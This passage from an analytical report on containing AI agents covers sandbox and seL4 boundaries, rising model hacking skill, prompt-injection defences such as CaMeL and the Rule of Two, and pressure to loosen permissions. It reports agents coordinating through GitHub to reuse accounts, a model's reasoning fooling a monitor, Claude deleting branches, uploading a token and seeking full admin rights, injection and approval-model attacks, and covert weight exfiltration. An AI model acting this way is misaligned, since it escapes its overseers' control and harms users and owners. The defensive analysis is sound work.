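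In a second example from the AISI case, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. Guillotine's ban on direct connections between models would not have stopped either exchange.

A stronger sandbox doesn't solve this problem, because each message is a permitted action. A shared package store is an example of the first leak on Lampson's list, storage that others can read. A proof that each agent stays within its own permissions would not rule out the group doing something that no single agent could.

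Partial measures can still help, because a worm spreads only if each hijacked agent hijacks more than one other on average. If each one reaches 200 others and 1% of them obey, the number of newly hijacked agents doubles every round and passes 1,000 in the tenth. If only 0.25% obey, the number halves every round and the worm dies out. Reducing the number of agents that share a channel can also slow or stop the spread. For software packages, a developer can go further and give each agent its own copy of the store, but that isn't possible for email, which exists to reach other people.

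### The rise in attack skill

The attackers' skill rose quickly over the year. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, and was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

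OpenAI then reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the model scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the test that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to cheat. The lower scores better indicate how a model would do against a well-maintained boundary, whose owners have already fixed the older flaws.

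AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in December both models compromised the institute's hardest simulated network without human help in every completed run. But their safeguards were off, and according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching and a setup error gave the models a head start.

A company network offers an attacker many machines and programs to choose from, so that result measures the attacker's skill better than the strength of any sandbox. There is less evidence about sandboxes. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier endorsed the verdict against off-the-shelf virtual machines, which came from a Trail of Bits test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber. Dinaburg also works for Trail of Bits, so his preference for better security practice shouldn't be taken as a recommendation of ordinary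 products.

Hardening still made a difference. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved every task that involved finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, but did not successfully attack fully hardened targets. It also barely improved at avoiding detection, succeeding 52% of the time compared with 51% for Sol.

That limit may not last. OpenAI calls a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. In its preliminary tests of Astra, the company could not rule this out.

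### What this means for small, proved boundaries

An attacker's skill determines which flaws it finds, not how many there are. Take a large boundary with 20 exploitable flaws, any one of which is enough to get out, and an attacker that finds each flaw with probability *p*, independently of the others. The boundary holds with probability

(1 − p)²⁰

Now take a small, verified boundary that has a 95% chance of containing no flaw and a 5% chance of containing one, perhaps because the proof assumed something false about the hardware. It holds with probability

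1 − 0.05p

| Chance of finding each flaw | Large boundary holds | Small, verified boundary holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 99.95% |
| 10% | 12% | 99.5% |
| 50% | About one in a million | 97.5% |
| 100% | Never | 95% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. As attackers improve, the large boundary goes from fairly safe to useless, while the small one's chance of holding levels off at the probability that its proof and assumptions are sound. The events of 2026 therefore strengthen the case for small, proved boundaries. They also make each remaining assumption more important, including the assumptions about hardware and timing that seL4's proofs rely on.

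None of the results above shows how a frontier model would fare against a formally verified boundary. Irregular's finding about hardened targets comes closest, but hardening a system means removing known weaknesses, which is much weaker than a proof. The flaws that AI found in the proof checker Lean show that verification tools can be attacked too.

Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple setup. They would run a frontier model's programs on a verified kernel with the safeguards off, store a marked value that those programs have no permission to read or change, and give the model weeks to try to do either. Failure would be only modest evidence that the kernel is secure, because a better model might succeed. A successful attack would show which assumption was false, and seL4's record suggests that the flaw would most likely be in code the proofs don't cover.

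A proof that the enforcing code was sound would not have helped Anthropic, because its connection was open from the start. Even with such a proof, engineers still need to check that the connection is closed. A much simpler measure might have helped here. Before each test, a short script inside the environment could try to reach a public website and cancel the test if it got an answer.

The type of enforcement matters as well as its size. Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents. Those that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, but one that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. The security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on the AI model that approves Claude Code's commands, which he says works 80% of the time, according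 to Willison. In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the approving model blocked the attempt.

An agent can't use persuasion to get past a rule that checks network addresses against a list of permitted ones, but it can still attack the program that applies the rule or misuse a permitted address.

### Defenders have the same models

The usual reply is that anyone can also use a model that finds flaws to repair them. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because ordinary models kept refusing to help with security work. More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, HackerOne and Trail of Bits, signed an open letter from OpenAI calling for collective action on cyberdefence.

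The reply is stronger for a boundary than for software in general, because a boundary's developer has the source code, can search it for flaws before any agent runs inside the boundary, and can remove a doubtful feature instead of repairing it. Attacks are also now cheap enough to run as routine tests. According to Thesis9, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run against AISI's network took a little over five hours and used about $50 of computing. At that price, a developer could attack its own boundary every night for about $18,000 a year.

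But searching for flaws does not remove the need to have few of them to begin with. If the owners of the large boundary find and repair 18 of its 20 flaws, an attacker with a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining two still has a 75% chance of getting through.

Someone also has to fix flaws once they are found. OpenAI had some of the best flaw-finding models in the world, but it left a publicly known flaw in place because it had not done ordinary maintenance. The problem is worse outside the boundary, where an escaped agent will encounter many systems whose owners have neither the money nor the expertise to make repairs. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that small businesses, local water systems and volunteers who maintain free software will need both, as well as tools.

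A developer's newest model may also be better at finding flaws in the boundary that contains it than any tool available outside. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal OpenAI model. The developer can ask such a model to inspect its own boundary, but a model trying to escape would have a reason to hide the best flaw it found. The model's honesty matters much less if the developer instead asks it for a checkable proof, as Tegmark and Omohundro proposed.

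## Can a boundary stay tight and still let useful work through?

Even flawless enforcement code protects very little if the permissions are broad. If the online shop's agent may read every file and contact any address, a verified kernel will let it send the customer records to a stranger. Researchers have begun to measure how much useful work an agent can still do with narrower permissions.

### What a narrow channel protects

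The easiest permission to measure is how much data can leave. The time a leak takes is the size of the data divided by the speed of the channel. The table compares a 256-bit encryption key, a list of 10,000 customers at 100 characters each, and a one-terabyte AI model.

| Speed of the channel | Key | Customer list | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes | 3 months | 250,000 years |
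| 1,000 bits per second | A quarter of a second | 2 hours | 250 years |
| 1 million bits per second | Instant | 8 seconds | 3 months |

A narrow channel protects bulk data very well but barely protects small secrets such as keys. Keys have to stay out of the agent's reach altogether, which is why Airlock gives its agent only fake passwords.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on outgoing traffic. A model's weights, the learned numbers that define it, are so large that stealing them would take an unusual amount of traffic, which security systems can detect and block. Anthropic expects these limits will eventually make it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, even for an attacker who has already broken into much of the company's systems.

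But a company that sells access to a model has to let its answers out, and answers can carry hidden data. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes a model of 2.88 × 10¹³ bits whose users each receive 240,000 bits of text a day. It estimates that hidden codes can carry at most about five bits per word, or roughly a tenth of the text's bits. At that rate, a thief who could collect the answers sent to a million users would need 1,200 days to get the whole model. Compressing the model to a sixteenth of its size first would cut that to 75 days. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) finds that checks on a model's outputs can limit this hidden traffic but can't eliminate it.

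The same reasoning applies to an adviser that can answer only yes or no. Since *k* answers can pick out one of 2ᵏ messages, a few are enough for some jobs. If one of the last 1,000 changes to the shop's code broke it, a programmer can ask whether the faulty change is among the first 500, keep halving the range, and find it in ten questions. The programmer can then test the answer by undoing that change, so a lie wastes only a few minutes.

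Writing the repair is much harder. A repair of 1,000 characters contains 8,000 bits, so the adviser would need 8,000 answers to spell it out, which would take more than five days at one a minute. The programmer would then have code written entirely by the adviser, with all the risks the narrow channel was supposed to prevent. The adviser also can't suggest a supplier nobody has listed or warn of a danger nobody has asked about. The restriction works for choosing among options that people already have, but it rules out most of what they would want from a more intelligent adviser.

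### AI agents on seL4

The number of bits an agent outputs is a poor measure of how dangerous its actions could be, because an order to pay a stranger takes only a few bits. Alhindi instead limits the agent's actions, using the seL4 kernel and its proofs of isolation.

Each agent and each tool runs in its own compartment, with no access to anything else by default. A language model chooses the agent's next step, but the agent can call a tool only if its compartment holds an access capability for that tool. Alhindi's software grants these capabilities before the system starts, from a file listing what each agent may use. The kernel refuses every other call, even if the model chooses it.

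Alhindi's main example is a team of five agents that pays a small firm's suppliers. The email agent can only read the inbox, so an email telling it to pay someone can't directly cause a payment. Different agents hold the bank tool's separate capabilities for approving and paying, so neither agent can make a payment alone. The kernel also attaches to each call a number that identifies the caller. A hijacked agent can't change this number, so it can't approve a payment in another agent's name.

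Alhindi measured the effect with AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office tasks in a simulated world and hides an attacker's instructions in the data they read. The test covered banking and workplace chat, with 249 attacked cases and 37 tasks without an attack, each run three times. It compared an agent that had access to every function with one that had access only to those its task needed, although the model still saw the full list. In a further test, a script replaced the model to represent an attacker in full control of the agent's code. The script did the user's task and then made every call the attack required.

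| | Access to every function | Access to needed functions only |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded by fooling the model | 48% | 7% |
| Attacks that succeeded with the agent's code under the attacker's control | Over 99% | 27% |
| Tasks done under attack | 46% | 43% |
| Tasks done without an attack | 68% | 58% |

The kernel blocked all 2,095 calls that the fooled model made to functions outside its permissions. With the script in control, the kernel blocked 73% of the attacks that had worked when every function was available. Attacks succeeded 52% of the time on the ordinary system, and moving the agent to seL4 without restricting it made little difference, so the narrower permissions account for nearly all of the improvement.

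Neither drop in completed tasks was statistically significant, but 37 tasks are too few to rule out a real loss of ten percentage points, which would matter to anyone paying for the work. Some tasks failed because the model tried to call a function it didn't need and the kernel refused.

For a hostile AI, 27% is a better guide than 7%. The lower figure is partly due to a weak model that often failed to complete an attack even after reading the instructions. The script missed no steps, but it pursued only the attacker's goals in the benchmark. A capable AI could look for other goals that its permissions allowed.

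The model was GPT-4o mini, a small, older OpenAI model. Attacks succeed less often against newer models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents. With no defence beyond the model itself, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of cases against Claude Fable 5 and in none against GPT-5.5. The researchers warn that attackers who adapt to a model succeed more often than a fixed benchmark suggests.

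Alhindi also used the best possible permissions, taken from AgentDojo's own solution to each task. Someone who had to grant permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more. The kernel ran on a simulated processor in a configuration that the proofs don't cover, so the experiment is better evidence about narrow permissions than about a verified kernel.

### Harm within the permissions

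Every attack that got past the kernel used only functions that the user's task needed. In about half of them, the agent had access to the payment function so that it could pay a bill, and the attack used that function to send money to the attacker. The access capability let the agent call the function without restricting whom it could pay.

A narrower grant would stop some of these attacks. The shop's ticket, which covers one rental from one seller for up to twenty dollars, can't be used to pay anyone else. But if the agent has to read an invoice to learn whom to pay, nobody can name the recipient in advance.

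Agents also misuse permissions when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists examples from the company's records. Claude deleted branches of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to the model being overeager to help and doing more than the user wanted.

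In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the fact that a user authorises a specific task, such as summarising a project's results, but the operating system grants general access to files, networks and programs, which the agent can combine in other ways. They propose that every agent start with a declaration of what its task needs, including inputs, destinations and steps that a person must confirm. The system would then create only the functions that match the declaration. For example, the agent might get a function that fetches data from one named site, but no general means of opening a network connection.

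Their design relies on the declaration being trustworthy, so somebody has to write or check one for every kind of task. For open-ended work such as "get the shop working", nobody knows at the start what the declaration should contain. If the agent drafts its own declaration, the person checking it has the same job as the gatekeeper who approves permission requests.

### The Rule of Two

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) names three properties:

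- The agent processes input from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check must approve what it does. The shop's agent has all three if it reads customers' emails, looks up their records and sends replies. The shop could accept emails only from known senders, block the agent's access to the records, or have a person approve each reply.

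Each option removes part of the agent's usefulness. Meta's examples include a research assistant that browses any website but never sees private data, and a programming agent that can change internal systems but reads only material from trusted authors. An agent can also switch between options during a session, such as by starting with internet access and no private data, then permanently losing the connection before it opens the private files. Meta concedes that these limits rule out some uses in high demand, such as agents that work in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

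The rule is designed for prompt injection, and Meta warns that it doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes. It is also a weak defence against a hostile AI, which can turn against its user without a malicious email and do harm with only private data and a way to send it.

### Safe agents in an unsafe team

Taken alone, each agent in Alhindi's accounts team follows the Rule of Two. The email agent reads text from outsiders but has no private data and can't act. The payment agent can see private bank information and make payments but never reads email. But the agents pass text to one another, so an outsider's instruction can travel from the inbox to an agent that has private data and can act.

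Alhindi wrote a check that finds such paths before the system starts. It lists what each agent can do and draws a line from one agent to another wherever the first can pass text to the second. Write R(U) for the set of agents that untrusted text can reach along these lines, R(P) for those that private data can reach, and C for those that can change something or send it out. The team follows the rule only if no agent belongs to all three sets:

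R(U) ∩ R(P) ∩ C = ∅

Four of the five agents belonged to all three sets. The check is reliable because it reads the same specification that the kernel enforces, so it misses no direct links between agents.

Alhindi then tested the prediction with a malicious email containing a genuine invoice and a note asking any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. The note reached the coordinator, the agent in charge of the team, in 23 of 40 runs. In 7 of those, the coordinator changed the account. No money was lost, because the invoices had already been approved with the old details, but the next payment would have gone to the attacker.

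In the redesigned team, a small program with no AI replaced the email agent. It extracts the supplier, invoice number, order number and total from each invoice and discards everything else. No account changed in 40 runs. If the redesign had made no difference, all seven changes would have occurred in the same team only about 1% of the time.

The agents also miss useful information. If a supplier writes "we'll deliver two weeks late", the agents won't respond, because they never see the sentence. Alhindi points out that this solution works only when a team needs a few fixed fields. An agent that summarises a customer's complaint must read it, so the designer has to remove the agent's access to private data or its power to act instead. The check also requires a fixed team, which rules out agents that create helpers as they work.

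### CaMeL and the origin of data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that addresses the case the seL4 experiment left open, in which the agent needs the payment function and an attacker chooses the recipient. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the system builds on his earlier idea of dividing the work between two language models.

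Suppose the shop's owner writes, "Pay the supplier's latest invoice." The first model sees only this request and never the invoice. It writes a short program:

1. Fetch the latest invoice.
2. Ask the second model for the account number and the amount.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

The second model reads the invoice but has no tools. An ordinary program called an interpreter carries out the steps. So instructions hidden in the invoice can't add a fourth step, such as emailing the customer list, but they can make the second model return the attacker's account number.

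To catch this, the interpreter tags every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). The account number carries a tag showing that it came from an email, and so does anything calculated from it. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy, which might allow payments to accounts on an approved list and require the owner's approval for any other. Alhindi suggests adding such rules to the seL4 design, in a compartment that no agent can bypass.

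Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that the tracking doesn't cover the loop that retries a failed program. Whether a rule blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit of it, and 256 attempts would reveal a 256-bit key. Garby and colleagues built an alternative in which a machine-checked proof covers both the tracking and the retries.

CaMeL's protection also fails in teams of agents, for much the same reason as in the accounts office. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which CaMeL protected every agent. One agent read a database entry containing a malicious instruction, and another put a summary of the entry into a request to a third. The third agent treated the request as coming from its user and sent private data to the attacker. Sending instructions and data through separate channels stopped every attack in their tests.

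### What CaMeL costs

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL provided strong security with a fairly modest drop in completed tasks. Researchers proposing rival defences have measured much larger drops. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL finished only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Researchers proposing an alternative have little reason to set up CaMeL well, so these numbers may overstate the loss.

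CaMeL fails to finish some tasks because it has to plan without seeing the data. An ordinary agent reads an invoice and then decides what to do, while CaMeL's first model has to write a program that works for any invoice. In tests by *MetaPermit* (2026), CaMeL blocked the attack but left the task unfinished in 5,581 cases. In 4,706 of these, it stopped after at most two tool calls.

Peters-Gill and colleagues left the policies switched off, so they measured this part of the loss separately. On a set of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Stronger models seem to be better at planning without seeing the data. One team member had also worked on the original CaMeL, so this estimate comes from a group more sympathetic to it.

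The policies further reduce the number of tasks completed. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. It finished 67% of ordinary tasks with one model and 71% with the other when the policies were off, but 37.5% with each when they were on. The identical result suggests that a more capable model won't recover this loss, because it still can't complete a task that the policies forbid.

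Their alternative reduces the loss by letting the first model declare, before it sees any untrusted data, which of that data the program may rely on. It finished 65 to 75% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model, and stopped all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures involved the same request, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the file's contents. Knowing where the data came from doesn't help here, because the user chose to trust the file. Garby and colleagues note that the same kind of case also defeated the original CaMeL, whose designers considered it out of scope.

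CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used nearly three times as many tokens as an unprotected agent on a typical task. With small models, *CapLite* (2026) counted 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL, compared with 28,000 for an unprotected agent. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL took an average of 26.6 seconds per task, about six times as long as the paper's own method. The extra tokens will probably matter less as computing gets cheaper, but users will still notice the delay.

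The approach is hardest to apply to agents that work through a screen by clicking buttons. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the first model write a plan with branches for whatever the screen might show. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four in AgentDojo. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their normal performance. An attacker could still display a fake button and steer the agent down a branch that the plan allowed. Rules about data help little because a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting an account.

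Some researchers treat this loss of generality as the purpose of the design. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, whose designs for agents "explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". A company can accept that limit for an agent that pays invoices. The limit matters much more for a general assistant, which people buy because they don't know in advance what they will ask it to do.

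### The pressure to widen permissions

Even a well-chosen set of permissions tends to grow. Anthropic describes its sandbox as safe but laborious to maintain, because someone has to configure each new ability and any task that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. Users can avoid that work by switching permission checks off. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with these checks bypassed. About half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

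The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users do so more often. Some of the experienced users' trust may be justified, since people learn which tasks the agent handles well. But a long record of harmless sessions is weak evidence about how the agent will behave under attack.

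Users who keep permission requests on soon stop reading them. By August 2026 they were approving 97% of requests, slightly more than in Anthropic's earlier figures. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they do pay attention when a decision seems to matter. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding project and replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but fatigue is the most likely reason for the decline during a session.

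Anthropic responded by having a second AI model approve or block risky actions by default. That model blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, a clear improvement on tired users, but an attacker can still try to fool it. It also rarely interrupts people, who found the previous rule inconvenient, so it is easier to leave agents running for hours.

Companies have a commercial reason to accept this exchange. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Some of that difference may arise because the most productive programmers adopted the mode first. But a manager who believes the figure will be reluctant to keep tighter limits while competitors loosen theirs. Babcock and colleagues predicted in 2016 that developers would adopt only light containment. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a mode in which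 their coding agents skip the usual checks. Nobody has measured how much of the loosening is due to competition and how much to convenience.

The agents also sometimes try to set up broader access than a task needs. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account, and the automatic check blocked the attempt.
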